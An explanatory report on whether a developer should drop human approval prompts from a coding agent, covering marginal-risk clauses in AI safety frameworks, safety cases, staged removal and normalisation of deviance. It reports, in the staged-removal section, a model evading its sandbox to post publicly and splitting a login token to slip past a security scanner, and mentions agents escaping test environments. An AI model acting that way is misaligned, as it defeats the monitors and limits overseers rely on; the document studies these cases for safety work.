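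Direct evidence of harm is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with the automated check. But these were not random samples, and people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work. The developer could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning consenting customers to approve either every command or only high-risk ones, then comparing how often each group misses planted errors or turns off the prompts.

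If each session has ten approval prompts and each takes five seconds, the developer's customers spend about 690,000 hours a year on them. In the first row of the table, that work prevents 0.6 incidents. In the second row it prevents three, but the developer could do better by correcting the database labels. If that restored the permissions to 90% effectiveness on commands the monitor misses, the system would have one incident a year without approval, compared with two if the developer kept approval and left the labels alone. This argument works only if the developer makes the repair and measures its effect before removing approval, because a plan to spend the savings on safety later doesn't stop any commands.

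Until then, the developer can narrow the safeguard. Suppose the monitor and permissions fail together mainly because of wrong labels, so that four of the five incidents expected each year without approval come from the two million sessions with access to live databases. If the developer keeps approval only in those sessions, approval prevents 2.4 of the four incidents, leaving a total of 2.6 a year. That is 0.6 more than with approval everywhere but within both limits, and the other 48 million sessions, 96% of the total, run without prompts. Users who see a prompt only when a live database is at stake may also read it more carefully, which the developer can test with more planted commands.

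## When rivals' weaker safeguards are said to make one's own pointless

The developer now knows roughly how many incidents it would add by removing human approval. Someone who makes the marginal argument can accept that estimate and still favour removal, because a safeguard that rivals lack may burden the developer heavily without making the world much safer. OpenAI writes in its Preparedness Framework that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". Anthropic argues in its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy that what matters to society is the risk from the whole industry, which no single developer controls.

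Other fields rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. The nearest precedent they mention is in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low, although strict rules apply to all of them. Even there, the reasoning applies better to the risk of theft than to the risk of accidents, because each new laboratory is another place from which the virus can escape.

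### What developers' policies allow

In October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework referred to this kind of comparison, openly or by implication. Microsoft and Amazon ask how much a model adds to the tools people can already get. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have had more specific rules:

| Developer and version | When the rule applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
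|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to prevent it | Loosen its own restrictions | Extreme emergencies only, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to act |
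| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Adjust its required safeguards in that area | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level | None beyond that comparison |
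| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold | None beyond that comparison |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding, but they don't cover every way rivals can influence its decisions. Its safety advisers also weigh the risk from other companies' models when judging ordinary releases, but OpenAI must announce an adjustment only when it makes one under the clause on rivals. Outsiders might therefore never learn how much a comparison with rivals affected the decision on an ordinary release. OpenAI has also announced a rewrite of the framework, so the conditions may change.

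In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the view that some measures do society much less good unless the whole industry applies them. The company has since released version 3.1 of the document, so the September wording may be out of date.

Meta's definition of its critical risk threshold includes a comparison with other models. A model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. Suppose Meta and a rival each release a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon. On a literal reading, neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the attacker could have used the other one. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies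 the test in practice. They also note that other developers may use Meta's models as their baseline.

Their brief describes no case in which a company had used one of these clauses.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This rule did not depend on its rivals. The clauses in the table were exceptions to it, but in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the rule itself.

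Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result none of them wants. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

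Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced the rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory studies finished. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the protections it might need later could be impossible for one company to provide, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

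These reasons lead to different conclusions. A company that cannot make a model safe enough on its own can still decline to build it, and Anthropic publicly committed to doing so in its old policy. Only the collective-action argument gives a reason to think declining would make things worse. Anthropic also reports that it adopted its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost. The impossibility it describes is a forecast about more demanding protections, which it had not yet had to adopt.

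In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its plans and recommendations are close for AI that could help with known chemical and biological weapons, and it expects to meet its own recommendation there. They are much further apart for AI that could automate research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and publish the results for outside review.

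Anthropic put conditions on its own use of the marginal argument. They apply if it finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers. Its risk report must then do four more things:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe any benefits of continuing
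- list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve it too. The value of the trust's approval depends on its independence. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October 2026 stock-market filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

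So far, Anthropic's published ratings have been too low to trigger these conditions. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) rated all four of its priority risks low or very low. In August the company raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but only from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic sets the ratings itself, so if it rated a risk too favourably, it would also avoid the extra disclosures. This is a realistic concern, since METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its "very low" rating.

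The policy also includes commitments that can make Anthropic stricter because of its rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those past the threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
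- **Every competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation the marginal argument is about. They also differ from OpenAI's clause when a company can't find out how careful its rivals are. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it has to confirm that a rival is careless before relaxing them. Anthropic has no duty to match its rivals in that case, because the duty applies only when it has strong evidence that they are careful. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains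 free to pause in any circumstances.

### Attackers who could go elsewhere

The marginal argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues say a developer could lower its safeguards against misuse to the level of a rival's equally capable model without adding to the risk if attackers know about the rival's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain no advantage from using both models instead of one.

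Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. Attackers may choose a famous model because they don't know that a less famous one would help them more. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a hosted model may struggle to run an open-weight one. They consider the condition about using both models the least likely to hold, because an attacker can combine the models' different strengths.

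An approval prompt is little use for testing this argument, since a user who wants to cause harm will approve the harmful commands. Suppose instead that the developer's coding agent also has a filter that stops it from helping with cyberattacks, and that one rival has dropped its filter. Of 100 would-be attackers, 80 know about the rival's agent, and 70 of them manage to switch to it. Each assisted attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the developer's filter stops everyone who stays. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.7. If the developer removes its filter, all 100 attackers get help, the expected number rises to 1.0, and the chance of at least one successful attack rises from 51% to 63%.

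The filter therefore prevents 30% of the expected attacks even though the rival has no filter at all. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions, all of which are invented:

| Assumption | Expected attacks with the filter | Without it | Added by removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 attackers switch | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 95 attackers switch | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 70 switch, and 20 attackers could double their success rate by using both agents | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
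| 70 switch, and the developer's agent is twice as useful to attackers as the rival's | 0.70 | 2.00 | 1.30 |

If nearly every attacker would switch to a rival's model, the marginal argument is sound and the developer could spend its money better elsewhere. The last row matters most for a company with one of the most capable models. If it removes its filter, even attackers who had already switched will come back, because its model is better.

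An attacker who targets an agent's own users can't switch to a rival's weaker agent unless they are willing to accept different victims. For example, someone who wants to steal one company's passwords by hiding instructions in a file has to attack whichever agent that company uses. Requiring human approval might stop some of these attacks, whatever safeguards rivals use.

### Harms that grow with each deployment

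Accidents happen without anyone seeking out the least protected product. Suppose the developer's agent has two serious incidents a year with approval and five without, and each of the four rivals has ten. Removing approval then raises the total across all five companies from 42 to 45. Three more customers lose their data, the same number as if the rivals had no incidents at all, even though the developer could describe the 7% increase as small.

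Williams and colleagues give examples with higher stakes, such as chatbots that offer bad health advice, damage users' mental health or assist suicide attempts. They add that harms from AI changing the institutions and incentives around it might also grow with each deployment.

The argument is weaker still for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. If four developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of their system, the chance of at least one loss of control is 3.9%. A fifth developer with the same risk raises it to 4.9%, adding almost as much risk as it would if it were the only developer. The true figure could be higher, because escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

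OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks. One danger it lists under self-improvement is that people could lose control of the system, and a rival's carelessness does not make that less likely at OpenAI. So it should be very hard for the company to show that weaker safeguards in that area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### How small increases add up

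Suppose every developer measures its marginal risk correctly and considers a 3% increase in total risk too small to matter. If ten developers in turn each lower a safeguard and add 3%, total risk rises by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water around it heating up. They also warn that a single company's defection could set off a much faster race to the bottom.

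The slow decline happens because each developer measures its own reduction against current safeguards, which already reflect everyone else's reductions. If they all measured from the level before the first change and allowed a total increase of 5%, the second developer would bring the total to 6.1%, so it would have to stop. That developer might reasonably object that the first had used up most of the allowance. Someone would also have to track the total, and no company can do that for its competitors.

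OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival gives only partial protection against this. Two companies that both make the promise cannot undercut each other. But a rival that hasn't made it can keep lowering its safeguards, and OpenAI could lower its own too, as long as they stayed slightly stronger. If OpenAI's filter blocked 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's blocked 20%, OpenAI could reduce its own to 25% and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI does not define what increase in risk would be meaningful.

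Anthropic's risk reports include a better check. Alongside the marginal risk, the company assesses what the risk would be if all AI developers had models and practices similar to its own. For the coding agent, five companies would each add three incidents a year, for a total of 15. A developer that would find 15 unacceptable should hesitate to add three just because the other companies have already added theirs.

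### Whether holding back helps careless rivals

The best reply to these objections is that a safeguard can make things worse if it drives people to a more dangerous product. This can happen even with accidents. Suppose again that the developer's agent has two incidents a year with approval and five without, and that a rival's agent would have ten over the same 50 million sessions. If customers annoyed by the prompts move 20% of the sessions to the rival, the total is 3.6 incidents, still fewer than five. If they move half, the total is six, and customers as a group would have been safer if the developer had dropped approval. The break-even point is 37.5% of sessions.

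This reply therefore depends on how many customers would leave and how dangerous their new agent would be. If the rival's agent is no more dangerous than the developer's own would be without approval, keeping approval is safer unless every customer leaves. The developer could also keep more customers by asking for approval only for actions that put a live database at risk.

Anthropic makes a larger version of the same argument about its position in the industry. It says that staying among the leading developers lets it make safety measures cheap enough for others to copy and speak to governments with more authority. It also admits that competitors may train on its models' outputs, learn from leaked research, or benefit from the investment its success attracts, without adopting matching safeguards. Anthropic calls these effects a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings and says it isn't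 obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers overall risk. It still concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees some merit in this case but points out that the company cannot be objective about it.

Other critics object to the broken promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying on AI law, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Calvin also cited a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing costly decisions, including a delay to its Mythos model and very strict filtering of biology questions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz adds that people had relied on the old promises in important decisions.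 A developer that relaxes a commitment because of its rivals also gives those rivals less reason to believe its next one, which makes any later agreement harder to reach.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for competitors to do the same. OpenAI halted some of its research runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and in September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo*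 (2026) reports.

Leading developers can evidently pause some of their work for weeks without losing that position. These pauses are weak evidence about what would happen if a leading developer stopped for a year. Each company also paused because of problems it had found in its own systems or security, and such a pause is easier to justify to investors than one over a danger the whole industry shares.

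Both companies want any measures beyond that to bind their rivals as well. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX echoed him. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing shows that the company will carry out most of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. The exception is its plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In November OpenAI called for common standards.

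The filter example shows what a common standard could achieve. With no filter at either company, the expected number of successful attacks is 1.0. If one company has a filter and 70 of the 100 attackers switch to the other, it is 0.7. If both have filters that work perfectly, it is zero. The first company to add a filter therefore prevents only 0.3 expected attacks, and the second prevents the remaining 0.7. A developer that drops its filter because its rival has none adds 0.3 expected attacks and also reduces the number the rival could prevent by restoring its own filter, from 0.7 to 0.3.

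A common standard works only if someone can check that each company follows it. Anthropic's policy proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards organisations could review the arguments on a voluntary basis until national regulation exists.

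## Writing the safety case, having it challenged and watching after removal

The developer's analysis supports a smaller change than the developer first wanted. The developer would keep human approval in the two million sessions a year that can reach a live database and drop it in the other 48 million. Before making this change, it should set out its reasons in a safety case so that people who had no part in the analysis can look for mistakes.

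### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain first formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Clymer and colleagues were among the researchers who proposed them in 2024 for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves, and governments could use them to regulate companies.

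A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments, which explain why the evidence supports the claims. People tend to leave out the arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. For the coding agent, the evidence that the monitor stopped 98% of planted commands supports a claim about customers only if those commands resemble the dangerous ones the agent actually proposes, and the developer has to argue that they do.

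Many AI safety cases rely on an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. A coding agent can delete files, so its developer needs a control argument, which is that the remaining safeguards would stop the agent from deleting files it shouldn't.

### A short case for the coding agent

The developer's main claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for its current customers if it asks for approval only in sessions that can reach a live database. "Acceptably safe" refers to the limits the developer chose before its analysis: at most five serious incidents a year in total, and at most one added by this change. Five supporting claims, with invented evidence, make up the case:

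1. The agent asks for approval in every session that can reach a live database. The product detects the database from the connection itself and ignores the customer's label, and it did so correctly in tests with deliberately wrong labels.
2. In all other sessions, the monitor and permissions let through about one serious incident a year. Those sessions should contain 480 dangerous commands a year. The developer planted 10,000 similar commands in copies of customers' set-ups, and 21 got past both layers. Approval would have stopped 60% of these, so dropping it adds about 0.6 incidents a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 0.9.
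3. The list of hazards leaves out nothing serious. The developer compiled it from its own incident log, attacks by outside testers, and incidents at its four rivals.
4. Something else now does the other jobs that approval did. The agent has a speed limit, and a separate log records who authorised each task.
5. If any of this turns out to be wrong, the developer will notice and can restore approval within an hour. Staff watch the alerts and have practised the restoration.

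Database sessions would still have about 1.6 incidents a year with approval in place, so the total is 2.6.

In the safety case, the rivals' experience supports only the claim about hazards. It can't establish the incident rate because, after adjusting for the developer's longer sessions, it is consistent with as many as 144 serious incidents a year across 48 million sessions.

Rivals' incidents and near misses are more useful for finding hazards that nobody at the developer had thought of. If four companies have run similar agents without approval and every problem they met is already on the developer's list, the list is more likely to be complete. This is still an analogy, and the developer has to write down the assumptions behind it:

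- The rivals' agents do the same kind of work on the same kind of files.
- Someone would have made a serious incident public.
- The rivals have no safeguard, missing from the developer's product, that kept a hazard from showing itself.

For example, if one rival's sandbox blocks network access, the third assumption fails for leaked passwords, and the developer has to look for ways its own product could leak them.

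### Objections that would defeat the case

Safety engineers use the word defeater for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the argument between them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked AI safety case. One is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so a comparison with human ability could understate the risk. Another, which is still open, is that nobody has derived the case's target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be in it. Reviewers can focus their challenges on open defeaters, though an open defeater doesn't mean the case will fail.

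The developer could draw up a similar table:

| Objection | Consequence if it is right | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The approval prompt relies on the same database labels that mislead the other safeguards | The change adds up to 3 incidents a year | A test in which every live database has a wrong label |
| Real sessions contain dangerous commands twice as often as assumed | The change adds 1.2 incidents a year | A count from a limited trial |
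| The planted commands are easier to catch than real ones | Both layers look better than they are | Commands from real incidents, or from testers who have never seen the monitor's rules |
| The monitor passes doubtful commands to a human | It blocks fewer once nobody is there to ask | The same test, with each referral counted as a miss |
| The next model behaves differently | The evidence describes a product no longer on sale | A repeat of the tests before each release |
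| The limit of five incidents a year is arbitrary | The product could meet the limit and still be unacceptable | A limit worked out from customers' losses |

The first objection would have defeated an obvious version of the plan, in which the product uses labels to decide when to ask for approval. Wrong labels were the main reason the monitor and permissions failed together, and in those sessions the product would not have asked for approval either. If wrong labels caused all four of the incidents expected each year in database sessions, approval would prevent none of them, and the expected total would be five incidents a year rather than 2.6.

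Even after answering these objections, the developer has to judge how confident to be in the whole case. The interval of 0.4 to 0.9 covers only chance variation in the planted test, not the possibility that the test was unrealistic. If the developer is 90% confident in each of the five supporting claims, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only 59% confident that all five are true. It would do better to put its remaining effort into the claim it doubts most than to add evidence for one it already believes.

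Researchers have begun to automate some of this work. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites projects that use language models to find defeaters and one that automates the review and updating of safety cases. Such tools could give the developer a first list of objections with little effort. But the developer should not assume that an AI reviewer will notice what an AI monitor missed, since Yang found that AI judges often miss the same things.

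### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A team that writes both the case and the objections may go easy on itself. OpenAI published guidelines that address this problem on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

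卜 (Bu)'s article for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI's safety case is supposed to be challenged. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone finds a problem that could undermine it, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately start a plan to pause all affected runs.

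The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They would therefore not apply to an approval prompt in a finished product. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

The dissenting report resembles a risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's arrangement is closer to Clymer's proposal, since the safety case remains and its writers must answer the criticism. For the coding agent, a dissenter would need time and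 access to run new tests, such as mislabeling a database, which someone who only read the finished document might never think to try.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried out the guidelines, but he wants more people to have a veto. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, because the three reviewers all come from one level of management. Anthropic involves its board only in decisions where marginal risk plays a major role.

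Fear can also keep the author of a dissenting report from being frank. Within about a week of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle why the three were dismissed, but whatever the reason, the remaining staff will write milder reports if they believe that dissent is risky.

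Outside auditors have less to fear, though their access is limited. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

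### Doubts about safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the study of the Therac-25, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this and give too little weight to evidence against it. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

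The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, illustrates her concern. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review (2009), found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The manufacturer left 40% of the hazards open, and an independent adviser approved its work without reading its reports.

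A dissenting report partly counters confirmation bias, because it gives someone the job of looking for faults. The Nimrod's adviser formally had a similar job. A reviewer who must run at least one new test and publish the result would find it harder to approve a safety case without reading it.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that serve only as a formality. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes a mild example in which a yacht's manuals referred to an electronic chart system the yacht didn't have. Some of the documents appeared to be AI-generated, and nobody had properly checked them against the vessel. An AI developer can just as easily generate a long safety case that describes a product it no longer sells.

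Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that many AI safety cases don't work like this, because people start writing them when the system is finished and argue mainly that tests found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made while designing it, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

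Their reply is convincing only if developers start writing the safety case while they can still change the design. For the coding agent, that means starting before anyone promises customers fewer prompts, when the developer could still correct the database labels or restrict permissions. After the promise, its staff would be under pressure to justify the product they already had.

### Removing the safeguard in stages

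The developer can check the predictions of even a good case by dropping approval for a few customers first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods revealed behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox to post results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack, a workplace chat service. On another task, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

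OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from these failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because each step in a harmful sequence can look acceptable on its own. It then replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity and restored limited access. The replay was an imperfect test, since the model didn't always try the same thing again. The developer of the coding agent could also test sequences of harmless-looking commands, since it has planted only single dangerous ones.

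David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. His objection is strongest for harm that nobody could reverse or contain. A trial is easier to defend when the worst likely result is a deleted file that the customer can restore from a backup. The developer could exclude customers without backups from such a trial.

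Suppose the trial covers a tenth of the eligible sessions. It would reach one million sessions in about 11 weeks. The developer can't judge it by the number of serious incidents, because even if the true risk were ten times its estimate, the chance of seeing none would be 81%. It needs to measure something more frequent, and decide in advance what result would end the trial:

| Measure | Trigger for restoring approval |
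|---|---|
| Commands in the first million sessions that staff confirm as dangerous | 16 or more |
| Planted commands that get past both layers in a monthly test of 10,000 | 35 or more |
| Serious incidents that approval might have stopped | One during the trial |
| Time for which the monitor is not working | Ten minutes |

The developer expects about ten dangerous commands in a million sessions. If that is right, the chance of seeing 16 or more is only 5%, but if the true rate is twice as high, the chance is 84%. The second trigger is set where dropping approval would add an estimated one incident a year, the most the developer had decided to allow. The time limit is short because, with the monitor off, permissions alone would let through incidents at about 48 times the usual rate.

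The number of serious incidents that triggers action has to change after the trial. Once the developer removes approval from all 48 million sessions, it expects one serious incident a year in them, so a single incident would not contradict its case. If that estimate is right, the chance of three or more in one year is only 8%.

A trigger also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's monitoring rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The developer could restore approval under the same condition, so that protection increases when staff are unsure.

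Restoring approval must also be quick, since every day of delay would expose about 130,000 sessions. The developer should be able to turn the prompts back on from its own servers, without waiting for customers to install an update. It should practise this with customers who leave agents running overnight, because their work will stop until someone answers a prompt. If those customers haven't planned for that, they will press the developer to leave approval off.

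Dropping approval a second time should require more than a week without incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises voluntary advice on AI training and testing that U.S. agencies published in October 2026. The agencies recommend that after an incident, developers check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

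### When departures become normal

Triggers work only while the people watching them treat a bad result as a reason to act. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how people can stop doing so. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In cold weather, rubber O-ring seals had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped.

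The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not damage the O-rings. They first found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material before it failed, and judged the risk acceptable. When damage appeared again, it was within their experience, and when it got worse, they did another analysis and accepted more. They judged each new flight partly against the uneventful ones before it.

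Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that people mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. She also found that the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by several without any, some signs were ambiguous, and others became so common that they no longer caused alarm.

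On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their data, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although normally those who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe.

The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Suppose 36 planted commands get past both layers in one monthly test, above the trigger of 35. No customer has lost any data, so the team attributes the result to an unusual batch and raises the trigger to 45. A few months later, 44 get through and the team reports that the result is within the limit. By then, dropping approval is adding about 1.3 incidents a year, a rate nobody has decided to accept.

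The clearest sign of normalisation is a team changing a trigger, particularly after a bad result and without new evidence about the hazard. Another sign is an exception that becomes routine. In 1985, NASA's booster managers formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

A third sign is that people judge how serious an event was by how it ended. During OpenAI's replay, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI rated the case low severity. That may have been fair, but a team that always judges events this way will learn little from near misses. Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even when something stops it from succeeding.

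Not every ignored warning is normalisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and that the executives told them testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. The employees had recognised the danger and said so, which is closer to the popular account of Challenger than to Vaughan's. It would be normalisation if the executives had come to see the existing security as adequate because earlier tests had ended without trouble.

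The developer can guard against this drift by keeping its original limits in the safety case and comparing every new result with them. Anyone who wants to change a limit should have to persuade someone outside the team, with evidence as strong as that required to drop approval.

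## How nuclear regulators judge such requests

Operators of American nuclear power plants may remove some protective features on their own authority. For changes that matter more to safety, the law requires them to get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, and to justify the change.

### Which removals need permission

Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and explains why they are safe. An operator that wants to change something the report describes must first apply the screening test in 10 CFR 50.59. The regulation's current text, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines a "change" to include a removal, so taking out a valve can require the same test as adding one.

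The operator needs an amendment to its licence if the change affects the technical specifications, which are operating limits attached to the licence. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
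- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the safety report relies on

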